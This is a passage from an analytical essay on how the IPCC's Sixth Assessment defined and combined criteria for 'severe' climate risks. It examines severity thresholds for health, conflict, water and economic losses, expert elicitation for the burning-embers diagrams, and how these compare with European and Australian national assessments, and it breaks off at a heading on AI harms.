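Alexandrova argues that scientists should keep mixed claims and develop principles for using them legitimately. Her account in *Can the science of well-being be value free?* requires researchers to make their value judgments openly, include the relevant parties and pay attention to conflicts between values, but they don't have to find the one true definition of well-being.

The Sixth Assessment does well on openness, since the IPCC published the definitions of severity, the guidance and the blank template. It does less well on inclusion, because a team of four to nine people produced each definition, though about 20 authors from other chapters advised on the eight groups of risks. Someone from a threatened village could comment on the draft as an expert reviewer, but had no other formal role in defining "severe".

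It handles conflicts between values worst, because leaving the row for importance empty hides them. The teams could have added a few sentences on who considers a threatened system important, who doesn't, and why, without taking a side.

A scientist can extend Betz's method to mixed claims by putting the definition in the condition, as in "If *severe* means more than $600 million of damage, the port flood is severe." Betz holds that a conditional statement like this is compatible with value-free science, because the scientist no longer asserts the assumption. That is right about a single statement, but someone still has to choose which of countless possible conditional statements to publish. If every condition in a report were about money, the report would ignore deaths, even if each sentence were free of value judgments.

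### Mapping more than one answer

One remedy is to publish several conditional answers. In *Cartography of pathways*, Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015) propose something similar for environmental policy. They want assessments to map alternative policies with their consequences and side effects. They reject the assumption that scientists can give value-neutral recommendations about the means of a policy, let alone its objectives.

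According to *A policy advice model for the IPCC assessments*, a summary from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), the map should cover a policy's effects on other goals, such as food security, energy security and the fight against poverty. If a policy would do serious harm, people should reconsider the goal as well as the means. For example, a government might plan to meet a climate target by growing fuel crops on farmland. If the map showed that this would make food unaffordable for the poor, the government could look for another way to meet the target or reconsider the target itself.

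Edenhofer and Kowarsch wrote about policies, but authors could treat key risks similarly. A team could list severe risks separately for readers who care most about saving lives, protecting property, or keeping communities in place. A storm that would kill thousands, wreck the port and destroy the village would be on every list, so readers could accept it as severe without first agreeing on their values. The port flood, the heatwaves and the loss of the village would each be on only some of the lists, so readers would know that those verdicts depended on values.

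The team would still decide which priorities deserved a list and whether the evidence for an effect was good enough to include it. *Climate science advice and values*, a 2024 student thesis, argues that Edenhofer and Kowarsch's model still faces inductive risk even though it leaves the final choice to policymakers.

Space is also a practical obstacle to assessing each risk under more than one definition of severity. The guidance for the Sixth Assessment advised each team that it could probably not cover more than three risks in sufficient detail. Using two definitions for each risk would have meant up to six assessments per team, and many risks had barely enough research for one.

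## How the Sixth Assessment defined "severe" for eight groups of risk

The teams could keep to about three risks each because nobody asked them to assess every key risk in the volume. O'Neill and colleagues had sorted the key risks into eight groups, called *representative key risks*, and each group had a team that defined "severe" for it. Some of the tests are based on deaths, others on money, and one on whether a community has lost the sea ice it travels on.

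### From 122 risks to eight groups

O'Neill and colleagues describe the sorting in the chapter's supplementary material. In October 2019 they had a draft list of ten groups, which drew on the Fifth Assessment's eight key risks and early submissions from other chapters. By mid-February 2020 the other chapters' authors had submitted 122 key risks, compared with 127 in the published volume.

Eight of the chapter's authors scored how well each of the 122 risks fitted the ten draft groups and the Fifth Assessment's eight. A score of 1 meant some fit, 2 a moderate to good fit and 3 a very good fit. Scorers could abstain if they lacked the expertise, and they could propose new groups. A risk could fit several groups, so flood damage to coastal hospitals might score 3 for coasts, 3 for infrastructure and 1 for health. Scorers had to judge each risk as the original chapter described it, without adding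 indirect effects of their own. Otherwise they could have linked almost any risk to deaths and scored it 3 for health.

Two authors turned the scores into a proposal, the whole chapter team revised it, and a consultative group of authors from other chapters discussed it in early March. The list was final by mid-March. The chapter gives the consultative group's size as about 20, while the supplement lists 14 names.

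The scores informed the list but did not determine it. O'Neill and colleagues say the method ultimately rests on expert judgment, and that they also considered how well the groups represented the full range of risks and how much the groups overlapped. The scoring was also meant to make the eight authors read through every key risk.

The final list broadened the Fifth Assessment's groups on coasts, health, food and water, and added one on peace and human mobility. The groups still overlap because some cover places and others cover human needs. A flood that closes a coastal hospital could count under coasts, infrastructure, health and water, so the same disaster may lead to severe findings in four groups.

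### Five steps to a definition

In May 2020 many of the teams' drafts described projected impacts ranging from mild to disastrous. The guidance directed the teams to focus on severe outcomes and the conditions that would produce them. It set out five steps, illustrated here with coastal flooding.

1. Choose the most prominent key risks in the group. For coasts, one might be the flooding of settlements.
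2. Mark in a table which criteria matter most for judging each risk.
3. Identify the causes that could combine to make the risk severe. Reefs that shelter the shore may die, settlements may grow in flood-prone areas, and policies for reducing coastal risk may be weak, all while the sea rises.
4. Write a paragraph on each risk, explaining how these causes could lead to an outcome that meets the criteria.
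5. Add a paragraph on whether the risks could become severe by interacting with one another.

In the fourth step, a team could discuss all the criteria it had marked or only the one it considered most influential. It also chose its own metrics. These choices explain much of the variety in the table below, which lists the chapter's main tests.

| Group | What counts as severe |
|---|---|
| Low-lying coasts | Irreversible, long-term loss of land, vital ecosystem services, livelihoods, well-being or culture; no global number |
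| Land and ocean ecosystems | Loss of a tenth or more of species, from local to global scale; death of more than half the individuals or colonies in a population; tenfold increases or abrupt falls in numbers or biomass |
| Critical infrastructure | Damage and maintenance costs several times the current level; disruption of life for a much larger share of the population |
| Living standards | Yearly economic losses that match or exceed those of the world's worst recessions; tens to hundreds of millions more people in poverty, or with disrupted livelihoods |
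| Human health | A sustained rise of more than about 2–4 deaths per 10,000 people a year |
| Food security | Tens to hundreds of millions more undernourished people; hundreds of millions more who lack key nutrients |
| Water security | 1 billion more people in chronic water scarcity; more than 100 million people affected by floods; permanent loss of parts of a culture, judged locally |
| Peace and mobility | At least 1,000 excess battle deaths in a country in a year; forced displacement or trapping of a large share of an affected population, with no global number |

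### Where the numbers came from

Some thresholds are based on past crises. The economic threshold uses recessions, and the poverty threshold uses the food price shock of 2007 and the COVID-19 pandemic. Others are based on present conditions, such as the about 1.6 billion people who already live with chronic water scarcity. The water team considered an increase of similar size severe. The conflict team adopted the number of battle deaths that researchers conventionally use to define a war.

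Whether economic losses from climate change count as severe depends heavily on which recessions they are compared with and which studies a reader accepts. World output fell by about 5% in the recession of 2008–2009 and about 3% in the pandemic year of 2020. Some studies estimate that about 4°C of warming would reduce world output in 2100 by 10–23%, far more than either recession did. Studies with other methods or milder assumptions find losses of 1–8%, which might not count as severe. O'Neill and colleagues did not include the Great Depression of the 1930s, which was deeper than both recent recessions and would have set a higher threshold.

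A recession is also an imperfect model for this kind of loss. In a recession, people lose income they already had, whereas the projected losses are relative to a future without warming. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for 80 years, it would be 4.9 times its present size, or 4.4 times after a 10% loss. But economies recover from recessions, while the losses from warming would recur every year.

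The flood threshold is a total of 100 million people affected a year, double today's figure of about 50 million. At 2°C of warming, the projections run from 50 million to 150 million, or from no change to a tripling. The chapter's executive summary nevertheless states with high confidence that water-related disasters "would" become severe at 1.5–2°C if exposure or vulnerability is high or adaptation is low. The projections assume today's population, and more building on flood plains would raise them, but by themselves they support "could" better than "would".

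Chronic water scarcity means that less than 1,000 cubic metres of renewable fresh water is available per person per year for all uses, including farming. The measure is based on where people live rather than what happens to them, so a household in a rich desert city that desalinates seawater counts the same as a family whose well has run dry.

The ecosystem test does not specify the size of the area. A lake that loses two of its 20 fish species has lost a tenth of them, which seems enough to count as severe at a local scale. Losing the same proportion worldwide would be one of the largest losses of life in the planet's history.

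### Why some teams refused a global number

The coastal team described severity qualitatively because people differ in the losses they will tolerate and places differ in how far they can adapt. That is a fair reason, but it isn't unique to coasts. People also differ in how many deaths or how much poverty they will tolerate, and the teams for health and living standards still set numbers. The coastal team could have used figures such as the 250 million people now exposed to yearly coastal floods. A number would have made its judgments easier to check, though it might have failed to reflect the loss of a small island.

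The case against a global number is stronger for cultural uses of water. O'Neill and colleagues would consider a community severely affected if it lost the dominant environmental feature on which its cultural identity depends. Travel on sea ice gives Inuit communities freedom and supports their mental well-being, and it has no equivalent in places where people have never travelled that way. A worldwide count would have to add the loss of such travel to the loss of a sacred glacier in the Andes, and there is no obvious unit for measuring both.

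Human mobility poses a different problem, because moving can be either the harm or the way to avoid it. Suppose 500 people leave one village for better jobs in a city, and 500 leave another to escape a flood. In a third village, nobody leaves because the residents are too poor to get away from the next flood. A threshold based on the number of migrants would treat the first two villages alike and miss the third, although O'Neill and colleagues count involuntary *immobility* as a severe risk.

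The available projections mix these cases. One projects 51 million internal migrants across South Asia, Latin America and Africa in 2050 under low warming and 118 million under high warming, but most of them would also have other reasons to move. The team therefore compared forced movement, or forced staying, with a population's normal mobility. In *Defining severe risks related to mobility from climate change*, Gilmore, Wrathall and colleagues (2024) later tried to make this approach easier to use by describing how mobility risks emerge.

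### How many deaths make a health risk severe

The health team explained its threshold in more detail than most. It looked for causes of death that already have a substantial effect worldwide and chose road accidents and COVID-19. Their death rates, 1.6 and about 4 per 10,000 people a year, roughly match the ends of the team's threshold range of 2–4.

The table converts these rates into numbers of deaths, using a world population of about 7.74 billion, inferred from the supplement's figures for 2019. The last two rows give the chapter's projections for heat in 2100 for a society with high vulnerability.

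| | Deaths per 10,000 people a year | Deaths a year in a population of 7.74 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Road accidents | 1.6 | 1.2 million |
| Severe, lower end | 2 | 1.5 million |
| Severe, upper end | 4 | 3.1 million |
| Cancer | 13 | 10.1 million |
| Heat in 2100, medium warming | about 1 | 0.8 million |
| Heat in 2100, high warming | up to 7 | 5.4 million |

This is a high threshold. If climate change killed as many people as road accidents do worldwide, the effect would fall just short of severe.

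The upper end may be slightly too high. The chapter calls the COVID-19 figure an annualised rate, and the supplement gives it as 3.81, based on 2.97 million deaths up to April 2021. But dividing 2.97 million by a world population of 7.8 billion already gives 3.81 per 10,000 people, with no adjustment for time. The first deaths occurred about fifteen months earlier, so a true yearly rate would be closer to 3.

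By either figure, heat deaths would be severe under high warming but not under medium warming. The projections come from *Valuing the Global Mortality Consequences of Climate Change* (Carleton, Jina and colleagues, 2020). The researchers used death records from 40 countries to estimate how temperature affects mortality, and allowed the effect to weaken as people grow richer and get used to heat. They then ran about 1,000 simulations with different climate models and statistical estimates.

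"Up to 7" suggests a maximum, but in the 2022 revision of the study it is the average of the simulations.

| Change in deaths per 10,000 people in 2100 | Medium warming (RCP4.5) | High warming (RCP8.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.1 | 7.3 |
| Median | 0.4 | 4.2 |
| 10th to 90th percentile | −3.6 to 6.2 | −2.2 to 19.7 |

Under high warming, a few simulations with very large rises pull the mean well above the median. The median still passes the severity threshold, but a quarter of the simulations gave a rise of 0.6 or less. Severe outcomes are also possible under medium warming, where a tenth of the simulations gave a rise above 6.

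The values can be negative because Carleton and colleagues estimated the net effect of temperature, including deaths that milder winters would prevent, so a global average can hide a good deal of harm. Under high warming, they project 14 more deaths a year per 10,000 people in Accra, Ghana, and 15 fewer in Berlin. If the two cities had equal populations, their combined death rate would fall slightly, even though the rise in Accra alone would be at least three times the severity threshold.

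Carleton and colleagues also estimated that, with today's incomes and habits, high warming would raise the death rate by an average of about 22 per 10,000. Higher incomes would reduce that rise to 10, and further adaptation to heat would reduce it to 7. The risk would still be severe at 7, but limiting warming to the medium scenario would bring it below severe.

### Checking the figures for infants in Africa

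The health team applied the same threshold of 2–4 to smaller groups, including infants in Africa, whose yearly death rate from diarrhoea is about 53 per 10,000. O'Neill and colleagues wrote that an increase of only 5% in that rate would create a severe risk, "CMR of 2.0". CMR, the crude mortality rate, is the number of deaths divided by the population.

The arithmetic is slightly off:

53 × 5% = 2.65 extra deaths per 10,000.

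A rise of 3.8% would be enough to reach 2.0, the lower end of the range, but it would take 7.5% to reach 4, the upper end. The authors may have meant that 5% is enough to pass 2.0, which is true. Either way, the conclusion holds for the lower end but not the upper end.

They reasonably argue that such a rise is plausible. They cite research in which cases of diarrhoea increase by 7% for each degree of warming, with a likely range of 3% to 10%. If deaths rose in proportion, one degree would add 3.7 deaths per 10,000 infants, with a range of 1.6 to 5.3. This assumes that African children remain as vulnerable as they were in 2019, although O'Neill and colleagues expect diarrhoea rates in Sub-Saharan Africa to keep falling.

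The corresponding calculation for malaria is correct. In 2019 malaria killed about 37 of every 10,000 infants in the same group. High warming could expose 14–27% more people to the disease, which gives the chapter's figure of 5.2–10.1 extra deaths per 10,000.

These verdicts depend heavily on which group is chosen. A 5% rise in infant deaths from diarrhoea would mean about 9,300 more deaths a year, while a risk that is severe worldwide would mean at least 1.5 million. For all children under 15 in Sub-Saharan Africa, the chapter reports a projected rise in diarrhoea deaths of 0.56 per 10,000 by 2030, which is well below the threshold.

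### The conditions that make a risk severe

In addition to a test for severity, each team needed to identify the *severity conditions*, the combination of warming, exposure and vulnerability, and adaptation under which its risks would meet the test. It rated each of these as high, medium or low, though the guidance asked for only high or low for adaptation. High adaptation means close to the maximum possible, and low means that today's trends continue.

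O’Neill and colleagues brought the results together in a figure with three coloured circles for each combination. Dots show the confidence level, and stars show whether the risk would be severe broadly, even worldwide, or only for specific places, sectors or groups. These are some of the combinations in the table behind the figure:

| Risk | Warming | Exposure and vulnerability | Adaptation | Scope | Confidence |
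|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed conflict | High | High | Low | Broad | Low |
| Loss of world economic output | High | Not fully assessed | Low | Broad | Medium |
| Direct damage to infrastructure | High | Medium | Low | Broad | High |
| Poverty | Medium | High | Low | Broad | Medium |
| Mass deaths of plants and animals | Low | High | Low | Broad | High |
| Water scarcity | Low | Medium | High | Broad | High |
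| Loss of cultural uses of water | Low | High | High | Specific | Medium |
| Harm to Arctic and reef-dependent communities | Low | High | High | Specific | High |

In the poverty row, for example, the team had medium confidence that poverty would become severe under medium warming if people were highly vulnerable and adapted no faster than now. According to the IPCC caption, the figure does not cover every set of conditions for severity, so the absence of a combination does not show that it is safe.

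The main finding is that, for most groups, risk becomes broadly severe only when high warming combines with high vulnerability, low adaptation or both. O'Neill and colleagues add that rich societies can also be highly vulnerable, because they too build homes and power stations on exposed coasts.

Some risks become severe without high warming. Marine heatwaves and other extremes have already killed more than half the individuals in some populations, which meets the ecosystem test. Water scarcity could become severe at about 2°C. Most teams expected severe risks by the end of the century, but some expected them at 1.5°C or 2°C, possibly well before 2050. The coastal team considered some risks already severe, and mentioned Typhoon Haiyan, which killed more than 6,000 people in 2013.

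The figure's last three rows also suggest that severe risks can persist despite high adaptation, but the evidence for this is weaker than the confidence dots imply. For Arctic and reef-dependent communities, the team had high confidence that 1.5–2°C of warming would cause severe losses, but found only limited evidence and medium agreement that ambitious adaptation might not prevent them. The table combines the two findings into one row with high confidence.

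For water scarcity, the supporting text discusses dams and water transfers that governments might not build in time. This is a reason to expect too little adaptation, but it does not show that scarcity would stay severe even if governments did nearly everything possible. That claim is best supported for losses such as sea ice, which no engineering can replace. Three of the chapter's authors, Magnan, O'Neill and Garschagen, later concluded in *Further understanding "severe climate risk"* (2023) that severe climate risks remain largely under-studied.

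### Whether "severe" means the same in each group

The guidance told teams that the levels of exposure, vulnerability and adaptation had meaning within a group but not necessarily between groups, and that nobody intended to harmonise them. It warned against reading the figure as a ranking, in which water is in more danger than human health because risks to water become severe at less warming.

The teams used the levels differently. The water and infrastructure teams rated present-day vulnerability as medium, while the teams covering armed conflict and insect-borne diseases rated present-day conditions as high. The teams were supposed to share a definition of warming, but the food team called an RCP6.0 scenario "high warming", while elsewhere in the chapter RCP6.0 counts as medium.

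The severity thresholds are not comparable either, even between the two that count deaths. In a country of 50 million people, the health threshold of 2–4 deaths per 10,000 would require 10,000 to 20,000 deaths, 10 to 20 times the other threshold of 1,000 battle deaths.

| Population | 1,000 battle deaths, per 10,000 people | Deaths needed for a severe health risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10 | 200–400 |
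| 5 million | 2 | 1,000–2,000 |
| 50 million | 0.2 | 10,000–20,000 |
| 1 billion | 0.01 | 200,000–400,000 |

The conflict test is easier to meet in large countries than in small ones. In a country of 1 million people, a war that killed 500 soldiers a year would not count as severe by its number of battle deaths, but heat that killed 500 people a year would. The conflict and heat tests agree only in countries of about 2.5 to 5 million people.

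A lower threshold for war makes sense in most countries, because battle deaths leave out people who die of hunger or disease caused by the fighting. O'Neill and colleagues point out that wars also displace people, destroy property, escalate quickly and are hard to end. They also allow a conflict to count as severe because of such wider effects. A thousand battle deaths is therefore partly a sign of much greater harm, but the team did not estimate how much greater, so readers cannot tell whether a factor of 10 or 20 is about right.

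A similar mismatch affects hunger. The chapter reports a projection that poorer diets and scarcer food would cause about 54 extra deaths per million people by 2050, at about 2°C of warming. That is 0.54 per 10,000, roughly a quarter of the lower health threshold. The food team measured severity by the number of undernourished people and counted "tens of millions" as severe, so the same food shortage could be a severe risk to food security but not to health.

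The finding that some risks become severe with little warming also depends on where each team set its threshold. At 2°C of warming, the projected increase in people with chronic water scarcity is between 800 million and 3 billion, and at 4°C it is as high as 4 billion. If the threshold had been 3.5 billion instead of 1 billion, water scarcity would have become severe only at high warming. If the health threshold had been 1 death per 10,000, heat would have been severe under medium warming. The figure is useful for seeing what would make a particular risk worse, but not for deciding which of two risks a government should spend its money on.

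### Where the chapter and its supplement disagree

The supplement's table contains sentences from the teams' assessments so that readers can trace each row of the figure to its source. Several of these sentences differ from the published chapter:

| Subject | Chapter | Supplement |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that heat deaths would become severe | Medium | High |
| Threshold for water scarcity | An additional 1 billion people | More than 1 billion people |
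| Warming at which large losses of biodiversity may occur | Below 2°C | Below 4°C, or below 3°C on islands and in the places richest in species |

The supplement also rates warming as medium for one infrastructure risk, while the sentence beside it refers to low warming.

The most likely explanation is that older wording survived in the supplement. This happened elsewhere in the same document. The IPCC's *AR6 WGII Corrigenda*, a list of corrections to the final draft, records that the authors had to revise every Australasian entry in the table of key risks because the table had not been updated to match the chapter on Australasia.

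For heat and water, the chapter is safer to use than the supplement. For heat, medium confidence fits the wide spread of Carleton and colleagues' results better than high confidence does. Chronic water scarcity affects 1.6 billion people today, so the world has already passed the threshold as the supplement words it.

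## Combining the criteria into one verdict

A threshold such as 2 deaths per 10,000 people covers one aspect of a risk. IPCC authors must also consider how likely those deaths are, how soon they would occur and whether anyone could prevent them, and then reach a single verdict. The IPCC has never given them a formula for combining these criteria.

### Criteria without weights

In the Fifth Assessment, Oppenheimer and colleagues wrote that a risk can be key without meeting every criterion, though the judgment usually rests on more than one. The criteria they relied on varied from risk to risk. They called geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, a potential key risk because its consequences could be large and some exposed societies would have little ability to cope. For unique and threatened systems such as coral reefs, they looked for irreversible consequences and high importance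 to society.

O'Neill and colleagues kept this freedom in the Sixth Assessment, describing the relative influence of the criteria as "case-specific" and leaving it to the authors. They added that, in general, a risk is higher the more criteria it meets. These two statements can conflict, although "in general" allows for exceptions. An author who gives magnitude most of the weight may rank a risk that meets only that criterion above one that meets the other three. A simple count would reverse that order because it gives each criterion the same weight.

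A good reason not to fix the weights is that the criteria affect one another. An early flood is much worse than a later one if the town could have used the extra time to build a wall, but timing makes little difference if no wall would help. A high likelihood matters far more for a deadly heatwave than for a slightly warmer afternoon. Any fixed weight for timing or likelihood would therefore be too high in some cases and too low in others. Without fixed weights, however, two teams can reach different verdicts from the same evidence, and readers may not know which criterion was decisive.

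### Three rules and three rankings

To see how much the choice of rule matters, suppose a team scores each risk from 1 to 5 on the four criteria of 2022. A 5 is the worst score, so a 5 for response means that people can do almost nothing. A risk meets a criterion if it scores 4 or more. The team could then use any of these rules:

1. A risk is severe if it meets at least one criterion. Risks rank by their highest score.
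2. A risk is severe if it meets at least three criteria. Risks rank by the number they meet.
3. A risk is severe only if it meets the criteria for both magnitude and response. Risks rank by the lower of those two scores.

Here are the scores for three risks in an imaginary region.

| Risk | Magnitude | Likelihood | Timing | Difficulty of responding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure of an old dam | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
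| Summer heat in the city | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Salt water in an island's wells | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The rules lead to these results:

| Risk | Any one criterion (highest score) | Count (criteria met) | Combination (lower of magnitude and response) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dam | 5, severe | 1, not severe | 3, not severe |
| Heat | 4, severe | 3, severe | 2, not severe |
| Wells | 4, severe | 2, not severe | 4, severe |

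The dam ranks first under the any-one rule, the heat under the count, and the wells under the combination. The scores are the same under all three rules, so only the choice of rule changes the ranking.

Each rule has a weakness. The any-one rule would count a harmless event as severe if it were nearly certain, so the rule is better for a first screening than for a final list. The count ranks the dam last, although its failure could drown a whole town. The combination rule excludes the heat because the city could open cooling centres, but people will still die if it doesn't.

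The ranking by count also depends on the cut-off. If a score of 3 were enough to meet a criterion, the wells would meet four criteria, the heat three and the dam two, so the wells would rank first.

Some comparisons do not depend on the rule. Suppose the region also faces a river flood that scores 5 for magnitude and 4 for everything else. The flood is at least as bad as the other risks on every criterion, so it ranks first or joint first under all three rules. Authors can defend such a ranking without weights. They need a rule, or at least an explanation, only when one risk is worse on some criteria and better on others.

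### Counting the same weakness twice

Counting how many criteria are met is also unreliable if the criteria overlap. Chronic poverty in a fishing village, for example, could support six of the nine criteria that Oppenheimer and colleagues used. Poverty persists and limits the villagers' ability to cope, and the lists for key vulnerabilities and key risks each include both considerations, which makes four. The fifth is magnitude, because poverty can increase the harm. The sixth is probability, which concerns the chance that a hazard will strike people with little capacity to cope.

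The shorter list of 2022 has less repetition, but poverty can still affect all four criteria. If poverty means that more villagers drown and that the survivors take ten years to rebuild, an author should count both harms, but should not count either one twice. Suppose a flood would kill 100 people in each of two towns if nobody left. One town can evacuate, which would reduce its deaths to 10, and the other has neither buses nor a warning system. A team could reasonably give both towns the same score for magnitude, based on 100 deaths, and give the second town a worse score for response. But if the team bases magnitude on the 10 and 100 deaths expected after any evacuation, a worse score for response would count the second town's inability to evacuate twice. The team can avoid this by deciding whether to estimate the harm before or after the response.

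Overlapping criteria distort the result more under some rules than others. Suppose the team splits the last column of its table into two criteria, difficulty of preparing and difficulty of recovering, and gives each risk its old score on both. No risk's highest score changes, so the ranking under the any-one rule stays the same. The combination rule also gives the same result, whichever of the new criteria it requires. But counting the criteria met now gives the wells three instead of two, which puts them level with the heat, although nobody has learned anything new about the wells.

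### What makes a risk "high" or "very high"

The IPCC comes closest to written rules for combining its criteria in the Reasons for Concern, its five global categories of risk. Its "burning embers" diagrams show each category as a column that changes colour as the world warms, from white (undetectable risk) through yellow (moderate) and red (high) to purple (very high).

In the Sixth Assessment, O’Neill and colleagues define "high" risk as severe and widespread impacts that experts judge to be high on one or more of the criteria for key risks. This resembles the any-one rule, with the added condition that the impacts are severe and widespread. "Very high" requires a particular combination:

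very high risk of severe impacts, *and* (significant irreversibility *or* persistent climate hazards), *and* limited ability to adapt.

The definition is partly circular, because it uses "very high risk" to explain "very high". The top level differs from the one below mainly in its other conditions.

In the Fifth Assessment, Oppenheimer and colleagues set a stricter test for the top level, requiring all the specific criteria for key risks to indicate very high risk. The real levels apply only to global categories, but the imaginary wells can illustrate the difference. With scores of 3 for likelihood and timing, the wells would fail a test that required every criterion, but they might pass the later one if the salt water were permanent.

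The Sixth Assessment kept the Fifth's four risk levels but made the test for the highest one easier to meet, which matters to anyone comparing the diagrams over time. Marbaix, Magnan and colleagues (2025), in *Climate change risks illustrated by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC)*, collected all the burning embers in one database, but they present the Sixth Assessment's definitions as the scale in use since the Fifth. For unique and threatened systems, the change from high to very high risk came at about 2.6°C of warming in the Fifth Assessment and 1.5°C in the Sixth. O'Neill and colleagues attribute the lower figure to new evidence, especially the decline of coral reefs. That evidence is strong, but the easier test may also account for part of the drop.

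The levels also assume little or no adaptation. For the change to "very high", the experts considered separately how far additional adaptation could help. This made them less likely to count its benefit twice, because the estimate of harm didn't already include it.

### How the experts agreed on temperatures

IPCC authors originally reviewed the literature and used their own judgment to decide how much warming it takes to reach each level. For the Sixth Assessment, O'Neill and colleagues used *expert elicitation*, a structured way of collecting experts' judgments. Their version was based partly on the Delphi method, which medical researchers commonly use.

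Each Reason for Concern had its own team of experts. The stated team size is five to seven people, but the published lists contain five to ten names, perhaps because they also include subject experts from the group that ran the exercise. The experts first attended a briefing on the definitions and received tables of relevant studies, which they could add to. They then completed two rounds over about four to six weeks.

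In the first round, each expert worked alone. For each change of level, they gave the lowest and highest temperatures at which it might occur, a best estimate and their confidence in each figure. The best estimate was a median, meaning the expert thought the true value equally likely to be above or below it. The organisers also asked for reasons and references, then sent the answers back to the team without names.

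In the second round, the team discussed the answers online, this time openly, until it reached consensus. O'Neill and colleagues asked the experts to take the view of a "rational impartial observer", someone who has heard all the arguments and has no estimate of their own to defend. Authors who had not taken part then reviewed the results, and the temperatures did not change.

The team for unique and threatened systems agreed on these figures, in degrees above the 1850–1900 average:

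| Change of risk level | Lowest | Best estimate | Highest | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undetectable to moderate | 0.4°C | 0.5°C | 0.7°C | Very high |
| Moderate to high | 0.7°C | 0.9°C | 1.2°C | Very high |
| High to very high | 1.2°C | 1.5°C | 2.0°C | High |

By these figures, warming passed the best estimate of the level at which risk becomes high years ago. It had reached 1.4°C by 2025, which is within the range where risk goes from high to very high.

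O'Neill and colleagues describe the evidence behind each change. Reef damage was first detectable in the 1980s, at about 0.4°C of warming. At about 0.9°C, heat killed half the coral in shallow reefs across the northern and central parts of the Great Barrier Reef in 2015–2016. In 2018, the number of new corals settling there was only 11% of the long-term average. Arctic sea ice in late summer and early autumn had also shrunk by a quarter since the 1980s. For the change to very high risk, the experts considered measures such as enlarging protected areas and restoring ecosystems, but concluded that these were not feasible at the scale required.

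The team therefore had to combine systems as well as criteria. Reefs and sea ice are among the most sensitive members of a category that also includes mountain glaciers and small islands. If the experts had required most of these systems to be at high risk, they would probably have chosen a higher temperature. Basing the threshold on the more sensitive systems is defensible, since losing all the world's reefs would be severe even if every glacier survived. But it means that 0.9°C is not an estimate of when a typical system in the category reaches high risk.

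Not every team could agree on a best estimate. For the change to very high risk in global aggregate impacts, the experts gave a range of 2.7–3.7°C, and the organisers used the midpoint of 3.2°C to draw the diagram. For large-scale singular events, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, the experts gave no best estimate, only outer limits of 2.5°C and 4.0°C with low confidence. Reporting this was more honest than forcing an agreement, but someone who sees only the diagram may not notice that these teams didn't agree on a best estimate.

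### Scoring grids and the case for structured judgment

A scoring grid, or *risk matrix*, would be a simpler method, but it can rate the smaller of two risks higher. Many companies and public bodies place each risk in a row for its likelihood and a column for its severity, and the colour of the cell gives the verdict. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that a typical grid can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, because very different risks end up in the same cell. When the more likely harms tend to be the less severe ones, decisions based on a grid can be worse than random ones.

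For example, suppose that on a grid, a likelihood of 10% or more and a toll of 100 deaths or more each count as high. A risk is red if both are high and yellow if only one is.

| Risk | Likelihood | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical leak | 9% | 900 | 81 | Yellow |
| Ferry accident | 11% | 110 | 12 | Red |

The leak has almost seven times as many expected deaths, but the ferry gets the worse rating because it is just over both lines.

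A count of criteria has the same defect, since a risk that barely meets a criterion counts as much as one that far exceeds it. The elicitation for the Reasons for Concern partly avoids this problem. The experts gave temperatures with upper and lower limits, which preserve more information than a colour. They also did not have to calculate a verdict from scores, so they could consider how the criteria affect one another.

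Cox's criticism is strongest where good numbers exist. An analyst who knows the likelihood and the death toll can multiply them and doesn't need a grid. Many climate risks can't be calculated this way. Nobody can express the loss of travel on sea ice in expected deaths, and expected deaths would leave out the fact that the loss is permanent anyway. O'Neill and colleagues defend elicitation on similar grounds, as a common method when people have to decide soon and knowledge is not yet sufficient to support their decisions. The anonymous first round also makes it harder for a senior scientist to sway the others before they have written down their own views.

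Structured judgment also has weaknesses. The experts had either helped write the Sixth Assessment or were specialists who worked with its authors, so the exercise did not test the IPCC's judgment against that of outsiders. Rachel Warren, one of the three organisers, also led the team on the distribution of impacts. Reporting only a consensus can also hide disagreement. The Sixth Assessment's table gives only the figures each team settled on, whereas Mach and colleagues published the spread of individual estimates in their study of armed conflict.

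It can also be hard to find out why a team chose a particular temperature. Marbaix and colleagues found that the explanations vary from chapter to chapter and are often spread over several sections. In some cases, a reader would need a record of the elicitation beyond what the IPCC published. They recommend using the elicitation to collect a short explanation for each change in risk level. This would take little extra work, since the Sixth Assessment's form already asked each expert for reasons.

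### Official assessments with fixed severity classes

Governments often want a label for each risk that they can compare across ministries. The European Environment Agency's *European Climate Risk Assessment*, published in 2024, rates severity as limited, substantial, critical or catastrophic. According to PreventionWeb's *European climate risk assessment*, it covers 36 risks, several of which have already reached critical levels.

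The European assessment considers severity separately from how long a policy takes to prepare, how ready existing policies are and who is responsible for the risk, among other matters. The IPCC, by contrast, treats the ability to respond as one of its criteria for severity. Suppose that floods and crop failures are both critical in some country, but only the floods have a responsible ministry and a working plan. Under the European approach, an assessor can rate the two harms as equally serious and still show that the crops need attention first. An IPCC author might instead call the crop failures more severe, and a minister would not know whether that meant the harm was greater or the government was less prepared. The European method is clearer on this point and makes double counting less likely.

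The Australian Climate Service's *Australia’s National Climate Risk Assessment* (2025) also uses named levels. According to a summary by the consultancy Grant Thornton, the assessment rates risks to all the systems it covers as moderate to high in the near term and very high to severe by 2050. Monash Lens' *Is this Australia’s climate wake-up call?* gives the same 2050 rating for defence and national security.

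If labels like these keep the same definitions, a later assessment can show whether a risk has moved up or down, and authors cannot quietly lower the standard for a risk they care about. The IPCC's definitions of "severe" are harder to use this way because each team wrote its own and future authors may write new ones.

But risks with the same label may not have been judged by the same standard. A "severe" risk to defence and a "severe" risk to health involve different harms, and somebody has to decide how much of one equals how much of the other. Fixed classes also hide differences between risks in the same class, as Cox's criticism would predict. If every system in Australia is at "very high to severe" risk by 2050, a treasurer cannot use the rating to decide which one to help first. Ratings that span two classes make the problem worse, although they may be a fair way to express uncertainty.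 Publishing the rating on each criterion next to the overall class would help, because the treasurer could then distinguish a system that faces enormous but unlikely losses from one that faces smaller losses it cannot prevent.

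## How severity is already defined for AI harms

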